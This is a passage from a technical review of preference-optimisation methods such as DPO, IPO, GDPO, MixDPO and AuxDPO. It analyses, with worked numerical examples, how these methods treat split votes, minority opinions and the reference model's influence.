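Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. If the reference model gives an answer almost no probability, then at β = 1 the trained model does too, whatever people prefer. This can erase even a majority's answer, unlike the collapse caused by a small β, which wipes out the minority in a 70 to 30 vote. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the same broad family doesn't help, because the reference model's probabilities still multiply the result.

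To check how common the extreme case is, the researchers generated two random responses per prompt with Llama-2-7B and with Meta's smaller OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the scoring model's preferences were much more spread out. They suspect that differences in length are responsible. If so, in many of these cases the reference model favours a response because of its length rather than the opinion it expresses.

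### A penalty that matches the votes

Xiao and colleagues then look for a penalty that makes the model reproduce the preferences exactly. Let r_i be the score of answer i and π_i its probability, and let R be an unknown function. The model maximises

sum of π_i × (r_i + R(π_i))

At the maximum, r_i plus the derivative of π × R(π) must be the same for every answer. Preference matching requires π_i to be proportional to e^(r_i), which means that r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Putting these together, the derivative of π × R(π) has to equal −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

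R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants don't change the optimum, because C₂/π contributes the same total for every model. That leaves the entropy term with a weight of exactly 1, and no bonus from the reference model. On the 70 to 30 vote, the optimal model therefore gives A a probability of 70%, whether the reference model gave it 50%, 10% or 1%.

The theory depends on that weight of 1, which corresponds to β = 1. A smaller weight would increase the majority's lead, just as a smaller β does in DPO. Xiao and colleagues also test β = 0.1 and 0.5, but they first divide the scores by β, including in the target, so a 70% vote becomes a target of 99.98% at β = 0.1. Only their results at β = 1 concern preference matching in the ordinary sense.

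In its plain form, the method damages the model's writing. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to its own next tokens. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was about 7 after standard RLHF. After training with the entropy term alone, it was 2,344, and the model's sentences no longer read naturally. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose much less, from 5.48 to 7.15.

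They suggest that the cause is the number of possible texts. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about e^1,080 texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The entropy term rewards the model for spreading its probability over all these texts. To prevent gibberish, the scoring model would have to score meaningful text hundreds of points higher, when a gap of 2 points already represents an 88% vote. Training only on comparisons between fluent answers doesn't teach it to produce such a large gap. In standard RLHF the reference model's bonus supplies the gap, because it is far lower for gibberish than for meaningful text.

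### The conditional version

To fix this, Xiao and colleagues use the reference model as a filter. Responses whose probability under the reference model is at least a threshold α get only the entropy term, and the rest get the full KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues prove that the trained model then matches the scoring model's preferences among the responses that meet the threshold.

The guarantee doesn't cover answers below the threshold, including those that most need it. In the example, both answers meet a threshold of 0.05, and A gets 70%. Only B meets a threshold of 0.3, so the penalty applies to A but not B, and A gets 19%, slightly less than under ordinary RLHF.

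The experiments used a threshold of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Hardly any complete response has a probability that high, so the code presumably applies the threshold to each token separately, as RLHF commonly does with the KL penalty. If so, the proof doesn't strictly apply to the trained models, because it is about complete responses.

The researchers judged the results by a preference matching divergence. For two generated responses, they compared the trained model's split between them with the scoring model's split, and averaged the KL divergence between the two splits over the test prompts. With conditional matching, the divergence fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68.

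The mismatch is still large. A model would have a divergence of 1.57 if it were certain of a response to which the scoring model gives a probability of only 21%. The original divergence of 2.23 corresponds to a probability of 11%. Both divergences measure agreement with a scoring model rather than with people. Xiao and colleagues trained the scoring model on Anthropic's dialogues, which have a single label per pair.

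Llama-2-7B's responses also grew longer at β = 1, from an average of 108 tokens after standard RLHF to 254 after conditional matching with the best threshold, while perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. With the lowest threshold, responses were 256 tokens long at every β, which looks like the maximum the software allowed. The longer responses may be a side effect of the entropy term, since every extra token adds to a response's total entropy. A model trained this way can satisfy the objective partly by writing more, without representing a wider range of views.

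### Good and bad prompts under one setting

The reference model won't be equally wrong on every prompt in a dataset. Suppose people split 70 to 30 in favour of A on two prompts, and the reference model gives A 70% on the first but only 10% on the second. At β = 1, DPO raises A to 84% on the first prompt and 21% on the second. At β = 0.28, it raises A to the correct 70% on the second prompt but to 98% on the first. A very large β leaves both close to where they started.

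IPO has the same problem. In both losses the margin depends on the vote and β, and both prompts have the same vote, so they get the same margin. A margin that turns odds of 1 to 9 into 7 to 3 also turns odds of 7 to 3 into 49 to 1.

Hu and colleagues prove a general form of this result for any loss that depends only on how far the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers have moved from their reference values. These losses include DPO, IPO and several of their generalisations. Under mild assumptions about the labels, if minimising such a loss brings the model closer to people's preferences on the bad prompts, it must move the model further from those preferences on the good prompts.

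The theorem defines a good model as one that matches the votes. A developer who wants the majority's answer every time wouldn't regard the move from 70% to 98% as damage. But no setting of these losses suits a developer who does want the model to match the votes. Hu and colleagues show that as β grows, the optimum approaches the reference model, and as β shrinks, it puts all probability on the single most preferred answer. (For DPO this assumes that no vote is unanimous.) No loss in this class has the vote split as either limit.

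Their alternative, called TYPO, separates the two jobs. One part of the loss fits the votes without a reference model:

log(1 + π(rejected)/π(chosen))

This is the DPO loss at β = 1 with the reference probabilities removed. The other part is a KL penalty with a weight λ, taken in the opposite direction from the usual one, so that it averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. If A and B are the only answers, the optimum is a weighted average of the vote and the reference model:

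probability of A = (vote share + λ × reference probability) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, TYPO raises the probability of the majority's answer on the bad prompt from 10% to 65%. On the good prompt, the probability stays at 70% for every λ, because TYPO averages the vote share and the reference model's probability, and both are 70%. DPO multiplies their odds instead, so it strengthens the majority when the two agree.

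Hu and colleagues confirmed this with small simulations of three possible answers. With a tiny penalty weight and true preferences of 60%, 30% and 10%, TYPO settled close to those shares, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the top answer. In a simulation with one good and one bad prompt, only TYPO improved the bad one without harming the good one. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on Anthropic's dialogues, but they measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers, which doesn't test whether the model matches a split vote.

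### Ignoring the reference model when it disagrees

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change to DPO, focused on pairs where the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability. On these pairs, DPO's updates weaken as soon as the trained model improves on the reference model, even if it still prefers the rejected answer. The researchers call this premature satisfaction.

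In their example, β = 1 and the reference model favours the rejected answer by 3 nats. Training has reduced this to 1 nat, so the model still favours the wrong answer. But the margin relative to the reference model is 2, and the strength of the update has dropped from 0.5 to σ(−2), or 0.12. Without the reference model, the strength would be σ(1), or 0.73.

Their method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs and leaves DPO unchanged on the rest. The loss for one label becomes

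−log σ(β × (current log-ratio − max(0, reference log-ratio)))

where each log-ratio is the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. If this loss is applied to the 70 to 30 vote, labels for A use a neutral reference and labels for B use the real one. At β = 1 A then ends up at 60%, compared with 21% under DPO. The change can help a minority too. If 70% of people preferred B instead, A would get 7% under HyPO and 5% under DPO. In both cases HyPO strengthens whichever labels the reference model disagrees with.

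Reference models often favour the rejected answer. Yuan and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3-8B as the reference model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs. The better-trained versions favoured the rejected answer less often, but even the best did so in about 45% of pairs. Choosing a stronger reference model is therefore not enough to avoid the problem.

The same model was trained once with DPO and once with HyPO, with all other settings the same. The HyPO version ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, against 55.9% for DPO, and GPT-4 preferred its answers in 55.9% of direct comparisons. The gain in ranking is modest, and about 40% of pairs remained in the wrong order. Both runs used β = 0.01, where a lean of 3 nats barely affects the strength of an update. Reproducing the numbers in the worked example at that setting takes a lean of 300 nats, reduced to 100. Much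 of the effect must therefore come from pairs with very large leans, and length is a likely source of those.

The paper's main result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO in win rates against versions of GPT-4. The researchers obtained this result with two further changes: a reference model that had already been through preference training, and an extra margin of 10 nats required for every pair. When they removed both changes in tests on Llama-3-8B, about half of the gain over DPO remained.

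Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may do harm when the reference model is right and the label is wrong. DPO reduces the damage from such a label because its updates weaken early, whereas HyPO keeps training the model until it prefers the response wrongly labelled as better.

### What dropping the reference model costs

A developer can also remove the reference model from the loss for every pair. The loss for one label is then −log σ(β × log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)]), and training on a split vote leads to the same result from any starting model. At β = 1, that result matches the vote, with 70% for A.

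Developers rarely use such losses for matching. The best-known of these losses is SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024. It divides each answer's log-probability by its length and adds a target margin. Yuan and colleagues tried β values of 2 and 10 for it, but for two answers of 100 tokens each, dividing by length makes these equivalent to only 0.02 and 0.1. Ignoring the target margin, a 70% vote for A would again give A nearly all of the probability.

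Yuan and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on four starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. SimPO had higher win rates on all 12 measurements. But its average on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics was lower than DPO's for three of the four models, by 0.5, 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points, and higher for the other by 0.4. The largest gap was on the instruction-tuned Llama 3, the only one of the four whose average was slightly lower after SimPO than before preference training. On a 12-billion-parameter model, DPO had the higher win rate on two of three measurements.

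Chen and colleagues varied the reference model's influence by multiplying its log-ratio in the DPO loss by nine values from 0 to 2, where 1 is ordinary DPO and 0 removes the reference model. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with each value. While a model's weights stayed close to where they started, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, so a model can get better at ranking other people's answers while its own answers get worse. The researchers suspect that widening the margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired earlier.

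The reference model can also keep DPO from adopting the majority's mistake. Suppose 70% of raters share a misconception and the reference model gives it a probability of only 1%. DPO at β = 1 raises that probability to 2.3%, whereas the same loss without a reference model raises it to 70%. At β = 0.1 the reference model offers almost no protection, and DPO raises the probability to 98%.

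## Training on a country's divided opinions

Opinion surveys are useful for testing these formulas because they record how many people hold each view. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, turned surveys from three countries into preference pairs and trained language models on them. DPO moved the models away from the national distribution of opinion, and the researchers proposed an alternative called group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO).

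### From survey answers to preference pairs

The questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice survey questions on world affairs that shows how each country's respondents answered. Yao and colleagues used 469 questions for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa. GPT-3.5 reworded each question as casual conversation in several styles and wrote a reply for every survey answer. The researchers sorted the answers into six classes, mostly by strength of agreement, and gave each class its own token. A trained model produces a class token and a survey answer, then writes a reply.

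To make each pair, the researchers drew the preferred opinion at random in proportion to the country's survey answers, and the rejected opinion from the remaining options with equal probability. For example, 56% of respondents said that the European Union was doing a "somewhat good job" on climate change, so that opinion appeared in the preferred reply in about 56% of the pairs on that question. Nobody in the three countries compared any replies, so the labels rest on the assumption that people prefer a reply that expresses their own survey answer.

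The researchers trained separate models for each country, starting from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate replies drawn from the data, then trained it using DPO with β = 0.1 and the fine-tuned version as the reference model.

The optimum for this design is easy to work out. Let p(A) be the share of the country that holds opinion A. When a pair contains A and B, A is the preferred answer with probability

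p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

These vote shares fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with log p(A) as A's score. At the DPO optimum, the model therefore gives each opinion a probability proportional to

reference probability × p(A)^(1/β)

On the EU question, 56% of respondents chose the leading answer and 24% chose "somewhat bad job", which gives the same 70 to 30 vote as before. But the reference model had already learned the national shares, at least roughly, and DPO would multiply them in again. Even β = 1, which reproduces the vote when the reference model starts out neutral, would raise the leading answer from 56% to 81%.

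### Why the minority's margins turned negative

Yao and colleagues tracked DPO's score gap, β × h(chosen, rejected), on two groups of test pairs. The preferred reply expressed the most common opinion in majority pairs and the least common opinion in minority pairs. For both models, the gap grew on majority pairs but was negative and kept falling on minority pairs. The researchers conclude that conflicting labels can cancel each other out and that DPO does not learn minority preferences well.

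However, a negative margin is poor evidence for that conclusion. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of the margin:

h(B, A) = −h(A, B)

If training gives A a margin of 5 over B, every label that prefers A has a margin of 5 and every label that prefers B has a margin of −5. No loss can make both margins positive for the same prompt and answers. If the model moves towards the majority at all, the minority's margin becomes negative.

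Many survey questions have more than two options, so reversing a minority pair doesn't always give a majority pair. But the least common opinion still has a negative score gap at the optimum against every more common one, because fewer respondents chose it. On the EU question, 6% of respondents chose "very good job". Its score gap against "somewhat good job" is log(6/56), or about −2.2, at every value of β.

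A model that matches the survey can therefore have the same score gap as one that has almost erased the minority view. In both cases the conflicting labels balance rather than cancel out, as in the 70 to 30 vote.

### How far the models drifted from the surveys

The probabilities a model gives to different opinions are better evidence. Yao and colleagues compared them with the national shares using the Jensen–Shannon distance. To calculate it, they averaged the two distributions, measured the KL divergence of each from that average, and took the square root of the mean of the two. A distance of zero means a perfect match, and the maximum is 1 if the logarithms are in base 2.

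| Model and country | Reference model | After DPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia-2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

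DPO increased the distance in all six cases. For Pythia, it grew to between 2.6 and 2.9 times its starting value. For comparison, a model that always answered "somewhat good job" to the EU question would have a distance of 0.52 on that question, or 0.43 with natural logarithms. The average drift under DPO was therefore large, though probably not a complete collapse.

The distance has no direction, so it can't prove that the models moved towards the majority. Some of the drift came from answers becoming less consistent. In GPT-2 Large's answers for Pakistan, the class token matched the survey answer that followed it 87% of the time before DPO and 61% afterwards. In one sample answer to the EU question, the DPO model chose "about right", which wasn't an option in the survey. The results fit the formula's prediction of a growing majority, but the formula doesn't account for these errors.

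### GDPO's two steps

GDPO separates the choice of an opinion from the writing of the reply. The model first predicts a belief, which in this experiment is one of the survey answers, and then writes a reply conditioned on it. Its probability of giving reply y is

sum over beliefs b of P(b) × P(y given b)

The first part of the loss trains P(b). It includes a KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the class tokens and the national shares, plus a standard term that trains the model to predict the sampled belief. If 71% of a country answers "yes", this part is lowest when the model produces the "yes" token 71% of the time. Neither β nor the reference model changes that target.

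The second part is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt. After "yes", the preferred reply is the one that argues for "yes", and after "no" it is the other. Because the prompts differ, both orderings of the same two replies can now have positive margins. Yao and colleagues found that the margins rose for both majority and minority pairs. This rise shows that the model learned to match replies to beliefs, but not that it expressed the minority's belief more often.

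Training with each part alone confirmed the difference. The first part greatly reduced the distance from the survey, while the second did little to reduce it. GDPO therefore matches national opinion more closely mainly because it gives the model the correct share of each opinion directly. Training GPT-2 Large took about 16% longer with GDPO than with DPO.

The table of distances covers only the class tokens, and the replies were less reliable. GPT-4o judged whether each reply expressed the belief that the trained model had just stated. Replies from Pythia did so in 57% to 59% of cases after GDPO and 39% to 47% after DPO. Even under GDPO, a model could state the minority's belief at the right rate but often write a reply that didn't express it.

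### Small models and synthetic replies

Small models are adequate for testing which way DPO pushes a split vote, because the optimum in the formula doesn't depend on model size. They are less useful for predicting how far a large model would drift, which depends on how quickly it learns and when training stops. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of size. Pythia ended closer to the surveys than GPT-2 Large, but the larger model's datasets had 11 to 12 times as many training pairs.

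Because GPT-3.5 wrote all the replies, they differ less in style than they would if different people had written them, so the vote is easier to isolate. But the replies may not express the opinions clearly. On one question, 71% of Americans said they associated being nationalistic with the American people and 29% said they didn't. The reply written for "yes" calls nationalism potentially divisive and expresses doubt that all Americans embrace it. The reply for "no" calls national identity complex and says identifying with the country isn't necessarily an endorsement of nationalism. A model could reproduce the 71 to 29 split between these replies without giving readers two distinct views.

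Yao and colleagues also tested GDPO on human-written text, using Amazon reviews of 692 films and treating each star rating as a belief. GDPO again came closest to the actual distribution, and its reviews fitted their ratings best. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on GPT-3.5's writing. However, the researchers again assigned the preference labels without anyone comparing answers, taking each review as the preferred answer and a random review with a different rating as the rejected one.

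### When nobody has recorded the beliefs

GDPO requires data on which belief each reply expresses and how common that belief is. Surveys and star ratings provide this information, but most preference datasets don't. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring beliefs with a language model. They tried this on 300 of Anthropic's dialogues, and GPT-4 reduced the inferred beliefs to 23 statements, such as that a model should not promote illegal activities. They did not report training a model on these beliefs. GDPO also requires a separate model for each group.

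In *A-IPO*, Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) present a system that uses the prompt to infer what the user wants. It splits the prompt into smaller questions, retrieves and checks facts from Wikipedia, and predicts which intentions are present. It then favours replies that resemble the predicted intention. In the paper's example, a user asks which drink probably caused Ali Khalid's liver disease, and the system is supposed to use the cultural context. The researchers acknowledge that wrong guesses about users could reinforce stereotypes.

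They also prove that their method increases the preference margin, but only by adding a positive term to it. Suppose A gets 70% of the vote and the similarity term contributes 0.5 to the log-odds. The total still has to reach 0.85 to fit the vote, so the model needs a score gap of only 0.35 instead of 0.85. A larger total margin therefore doesn't mean that the model learned a stronger preference.

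The main test used REAL-PREF, a set of 7,303 items on topics such as food and religion. On GPT-2 Large, the win rate was 58.6% for DPO, 61.8% for GDPO and 68.1% for A-IPO. On Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 31.9%, 38.9% and 41.6%. The headline gain of 24.8 points is A-IPO's improvement over the untrained model. GPT-4 wrote both the culturally appropriate reply and the rejected one, and human annotators checked the data. Each prompt has one correct reply, so the test measures whether a model detects a minority context but not how it handles disagreement between people about the same prompt.

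Wang and colleagues also tested these methods on an extended version of GlobalOpinionQA. With GPT-2 Large, GDPO's win rate was only slightly higher than DPO's (49.3% against 48.8%), and A-IPO's was 53.2%. A win rate doesn't measure whether a model gives each opinion in the right proportion, so these results are compatible with the earlier distances.

### Allowing preferences to differ in strength

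Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, need neither beliefs nor group labels. They replace DPO's fixed β with a distribution of values and learn its shape during training. The loss for one label is

−log(average over β of σ(β × h))

Here a high β represents a rater who distinguishes sharply between the answers, and a low β one who is closer to indifferent. Every β is positive, so the paper assumes that all raters agree on which answer is better. It acknowledges that it models differences in how strongly raters prefer an answer, but not in which answer they prefer.

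MixDPO does little to preserve the minority answer when a vote is split. One version starts from a log-normal distribution of β with a median of about 0.1. If that distribution stayed fixed, a 70 to 30 vote would lead to a margin of about 7.7, and the model would give the majority answer 99.95% of the time when the reference model favours neither answer.

The researchers looked at results by subgroup on two datasets with varied raters, PRISM and Community Alignment. They measured the trained model's log-ratio between the preferred and rejected answers, without subtracting the reference model's. After ordinary DPO, smaller education groups tended to have lower averages on both datasets. The researchers compared MixDPO with DPO by subgroup only on PRISM, where Pythia's average was at least as high with MixDPO as with DPO in every subgroup shown, including those for age, gender and education.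 The paper shows these gains in charts and doesn't state their size in the text.

A group's average can rise while its dissenters do worse. Suppose 70% of a group prefers A to B, 30% prefers B to A, and the model's log-ratio for A over B is 5. The group's average is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2. If the log-ratio rises to 10, the average doubles to 4, although the model now gives the 30% their answer less often.

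The win rates are also uncertain. In the main results for Pythia on PRISM, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the DPO model's answers to the reference model's 51.1% of the time, and the best MixDPO version reached 62.3%. An appendix gives 58.7% and 64.0% for the same methods, a gain of 5.3 points instead of 11.2. On Community Alignment, the main results show a win rate of 35.9% for DPO and 47.6% for MixDPO, so even the MixDPO model lost more often than it won against the reference model it was trained from.

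### A separate model for each group

A developer can avoid conflicts between groups by training one model per group. In August 2026, *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, by Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, tested this with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used US survey data to define 13 groups by politics, gender, education, income and marital status. For each group, the preferred reply always argued for the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply argued for a different one. Groups in the same category, such as men and women, had equal numbers of pairs on the same questions.

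The researchers kept 265 survey questions out of training and counted how often a model's top choice matched its group's most common answer. After DPO, every group's score improved, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served group widened in all five categories. The table shows averages across the four models.

| Category | Gap before DPO | Gap after DPO | Best-served and worst-served after DPO |
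|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 5.6 points | 11.7 points | Democrats 53.4%, Republicans 41.7% |
| Gender | 1.8 points | 4.6 points | Women 48.2%, men 43.6% |
| Education | 2.1 points | 2.9 points | Some college 48.4%, high school or less 45.5% |
| Income | 0.8 points | 3.2 points | Low 49.4%, high 46.2% |
| Marital status | 0.4 points | 4.2 points | Never married 49.1%, married or partnered 44.9% |

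Zhao and colleagues found statistically clear differences in gains between groups defined by politics, gender or marital status, but not between those defined by education or income. Women gained more than men, who had scored higher before training, and ended up with the higher score. The researchers trained each model only once, so their intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

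Conflicting labels can't explain these gaps, because each model was trained on only one group's preferences. Republicans started further from the models' existing opinions and gained less, as the reference model's effect would suggest. But women also started further away than men, and they gained about three times as much. The researchers list other possible causes, including how divided each group is internally, but did not test them. Giving groups the same total weight in one shared loss wouldn't necessarily equalise the results.

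The models did learn something specific to their groups. On questions where groups had different leading answers, a model chose its own group's answer 40.6% of the time after DPO, up from 29.1%, compared with 28.0% for models trained for other groups. Training also changed behaviour on unrelated prompts. On Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong, Republican-trained models became less affirming towards the authors in all four cases, and Democrat-trained models became more affirming in three.

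Training a separate model for each group doesn't preserve minority views within a group. If 45% of Republicans choose one answer and 40% choose another, every training pair still favours the first. The labels look unanimous, so DPO pushes the second answer's probability towards zero. The study's score counts only the top choice, so a model that gave the second answer no probability would score as well as one that gave it 40%.

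## A mild majority against a strongly opposed minority

The share of people who hold a view doesn't measure how much it matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imaginary chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the developer trains on everyone's labels, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, while low-income students lose information they need to afford college.

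### A majority for the offensive answer

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with numbers. Each type of person has their own Bradley–Terry scores, called rewards. Nine people in ten slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and one in ten finds A offensive.

| Type of person | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
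| Majority (90%) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Minority (10%) | −10 | 0.5 |
| Average | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The average reward favours B by 0.6, but the vote favours A. A majority member has a reward gap of only 0.5 and chooses A 62% of the time. A minority member has a gap of 10.5 in the other direction and chooses A about once in 36,000 comparisons. A's vote share is therefore

0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.00003 = 0.56

If the reference model favours neither answer, DPO gives A a probability of 56% at β = 1 and 92% at β = 0.1. IPO gives A 65% at β = 0.1. A model that maximised the average reward under the same KL penalty would give A 35% at β = 1 and 0.25% at β = 0.1. Lowering β therefore makes DPO worse here, because it raises the probability of A when maximising the average reward would lower it.

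### What a label leaves out

A label records which answer someone preferred, but not how strongly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, strength still affects the data indirectly, because people choose more consistently when they care more. But this effect fades as preferences get stronger, since the 10% who object to A can do no more than never vote for it. Suppose the minority's gap were 4.5 instead of 10.5. Minority members would then choose A about 1% of the time, and A's vote share would be 56.1% instead of 56.0%. The labels would barely change, even though A and B have equal average reward at a gap of 4.5 and B's is 0.6 higher at 10.5.

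Shirali and colleagues attribute the error to the order of two operations, averaging across people and converting reward gaps into choice probabilities. The data reflect the average of people's choice probabilities, which is 56%. To recover the average reward, DPO would need the choice probability of a person with the average reward gap, which is σ(−0.6), or 35%. The two probabilities are equal when everyone has the same rewards, but can be far apart when people's rewards differ.

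### Why anonymous labels can't reveal the average

Collecting more labels doesn't help if nobody knows which labels came from the same person. A second population could consist entirely of people who mildly prefer A, with a reward gap of 0.24. They would also choose A 56% of the time. The average reward favours A in one population and B in the other, but if each person gives one label, both populations produce the same data, so no loss can get both right.

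Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this problem for two answers. Shirali and colleagues later proved that it arises with any number of answers and any continuous model of how people choose. One of their proofs starts with any population, adds nine indifferent people for every original member, and multiplies the original members' rewards by ten. The average rewards don't change, but the votes move closer to a tie. In the 90 to 10 example, A's vote share falls from 56% to 54%. With 99 indifferent people for every original member and rewards multiplied by 100, it falls to 50.4%.

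Repeating this makes the labels more and more like coin flips, whatever the original average ranking was. No method can therefore always recover the ranking from the labels, because coin flips contain no information about it.

### DPO ranks answers by Borda count

DPO ranks the answers consistently, but by a different standard, the Borda count, which is an answer's average share of wins against the answers it is compared with. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores in RLHF follow this count, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO and to data in which some answers appear more often than others.

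The proof starts from DPO's implied reward for an answer, s(A) = β × log[π(A)/π_ref(A)]. At the optimum, the derivative of the loss is zero for every answer. This gives

average of σ(s(A) − s(Y)) = average vote share of A against Y

where both averages run over the opponents Y in the data. The right side is A's Borda count. The left side is the share of wins that the model predicts for A, and it rises whenever s(A) rises. All answers face the same field of opponents, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher implied reward.

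If each answer is counted as tying with itself, A's Borda count in the 90 to 10 example is (0.5 + 0.56)/2, or 53%, and B's is 47%. With only two answers, ranking by Borda count is the same as majority voting. IPO maximises the average share of wins, which is also the Borda count.

The result assumes unlimited labels and a model that can fit any set of scores. It applies to implied rewards rather than final probabilities, which also depend on the reference model. When everyone has the same rewards, the Borda order and the reward order are the same.

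Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. A rater whose favourite answer has one serious rival can help the favourite by reporting that the rival loses to every other answer, including ones the rater likes less.

### When the middling answer wins

With three or more answers, an answer that few people love can have the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues show this with three equally common types of reader who want summaries of different lengths.

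| Type of reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Loves short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium-length summaries have the lowest average reward but win 50.3% of their comparisons with short ones and 50.3% with long ones. Against short summaries, they get 73% of the votes from readers who love long summaries, 73% from those who slightly prefer medium ones and 5% from those who love short ones, so the mild preferences of two groups narrowly outweigh the strong preference of the third.

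DPO's preference for medium is weak unless β is very small. With a neutral reference model, medium gets 36% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 64% at β = 0.01. Under the average reward, it would get about 2% at β = 0.1, with the rest split equally between short and long.

Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion, but some developers might want it. If we take the rewards at face value, a medium summary gives every reader a reward of 1, while a short or long one gives two of the three types of reader 0. A developer who cared most about the worst-off reader, as in worst-group training, would also choose the medium summary. The example shows that DPO doesn't maximise average reward, but it doesn't show that average reward is the better goal.

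### How the choice of comparisons changes the ranking

An answer's Borda count depends on the answers it is compared with, so it depends on which comparisons a developer collects. Shirali and colleagues show this with two equally common types and three answers.

| Type of person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Second type | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Average reward | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

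A narrowly beats B in a direct vote, with 50.2%. Against C, B gets 57.5% and A only 52.0%. The more often C appears in the data, the more this difference helps B. If the rest of the sampled answers are split equally between A and B, DPO ranks A above B when C makes up 2% of the sample, but B above A when C makes up 4%. Even though people's preferences stay the same, the order switches when C's share reaches about 3.7%.

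A and B are almost tied on both sides of that threshold, so the reversal itself hardly changes the model's output. The effect is larger when all three answers are equally common. At β = 0.1 with a neutral reference model, DPO then gives B about twice the probability of A, while the average reward would favour A by about 148 to 1. More data wouldn't correct this, because the calculation assumes unlimited labels for every pair.

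DPO's ranking also depends on how consistently people choose. If their choices become noisier, as though every reward gap were half as large, DPO again ranks A above B when the answers are equally common.

Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could happen with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each political group's rewards from its survey answers and calculated Borda counts under different sampling frequencies. The ranking could change on 306 questions (20%), and the top answer could change on 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking.

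In one survey question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Of the four options, which ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely", the third had the highest Borda count with equal sampling, although each political group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Nobody in these surveys compared pairs of answers, so the votes come from a model of how people would have chosen. The 20% is therefore a rough guide to how often real preference data would be this sensitive.

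### A reversal without any disagreement

DPO can also be sensitive to how often each pair of answers is compared when everyone agrees. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) use an example with three answers, to which everyone assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Their model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the best, middle and worst answers probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1.

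| Comparisons in the data | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 10 of each pair | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 50 of middle against worst, 5 of each other pair | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.895 |

DPO puts the best answer first when the data are balanced but last when they are unbalanced, and in the unbalanced case the average reward falls below that of the reference model. The 50 comparisons between the middle and worst answers push θ up so that the middle answer beats the worst. This also lowers the best answer, because θ controls both, and the ten remaining comparisons are too few to prevent it. IPO makes the same reversal but moves less far.

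This failure occurs only when the model is too restricted to fit the rewards. A model that could adjust each answer separately would fit all three pairs exactly, regardless of the number of comparisons. In the examples by Shirali and colleagues, the model can adjust each answer separately, but no single set of scores can reproduce the votes of people who disagree. In both cases a perfect fit is impossible, and the loss fits the most frequent comparisons best.

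Gopalan and colleagues argue that real language models are restricted in this sense, since they have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers. The restriction holds across a whole dataset, but a model with billions of parameters can easily give three particular texts any probabilities. The one-parameter example therefore shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in large models.

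The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each answer in the dataset. These numbers absorb the part of the rewards that the model can't express. A penalty keeps them from absorbing anything that RLHF would use to update the model. In the example, AuxDPO gives the best answer a probability of 51% with both datasets.

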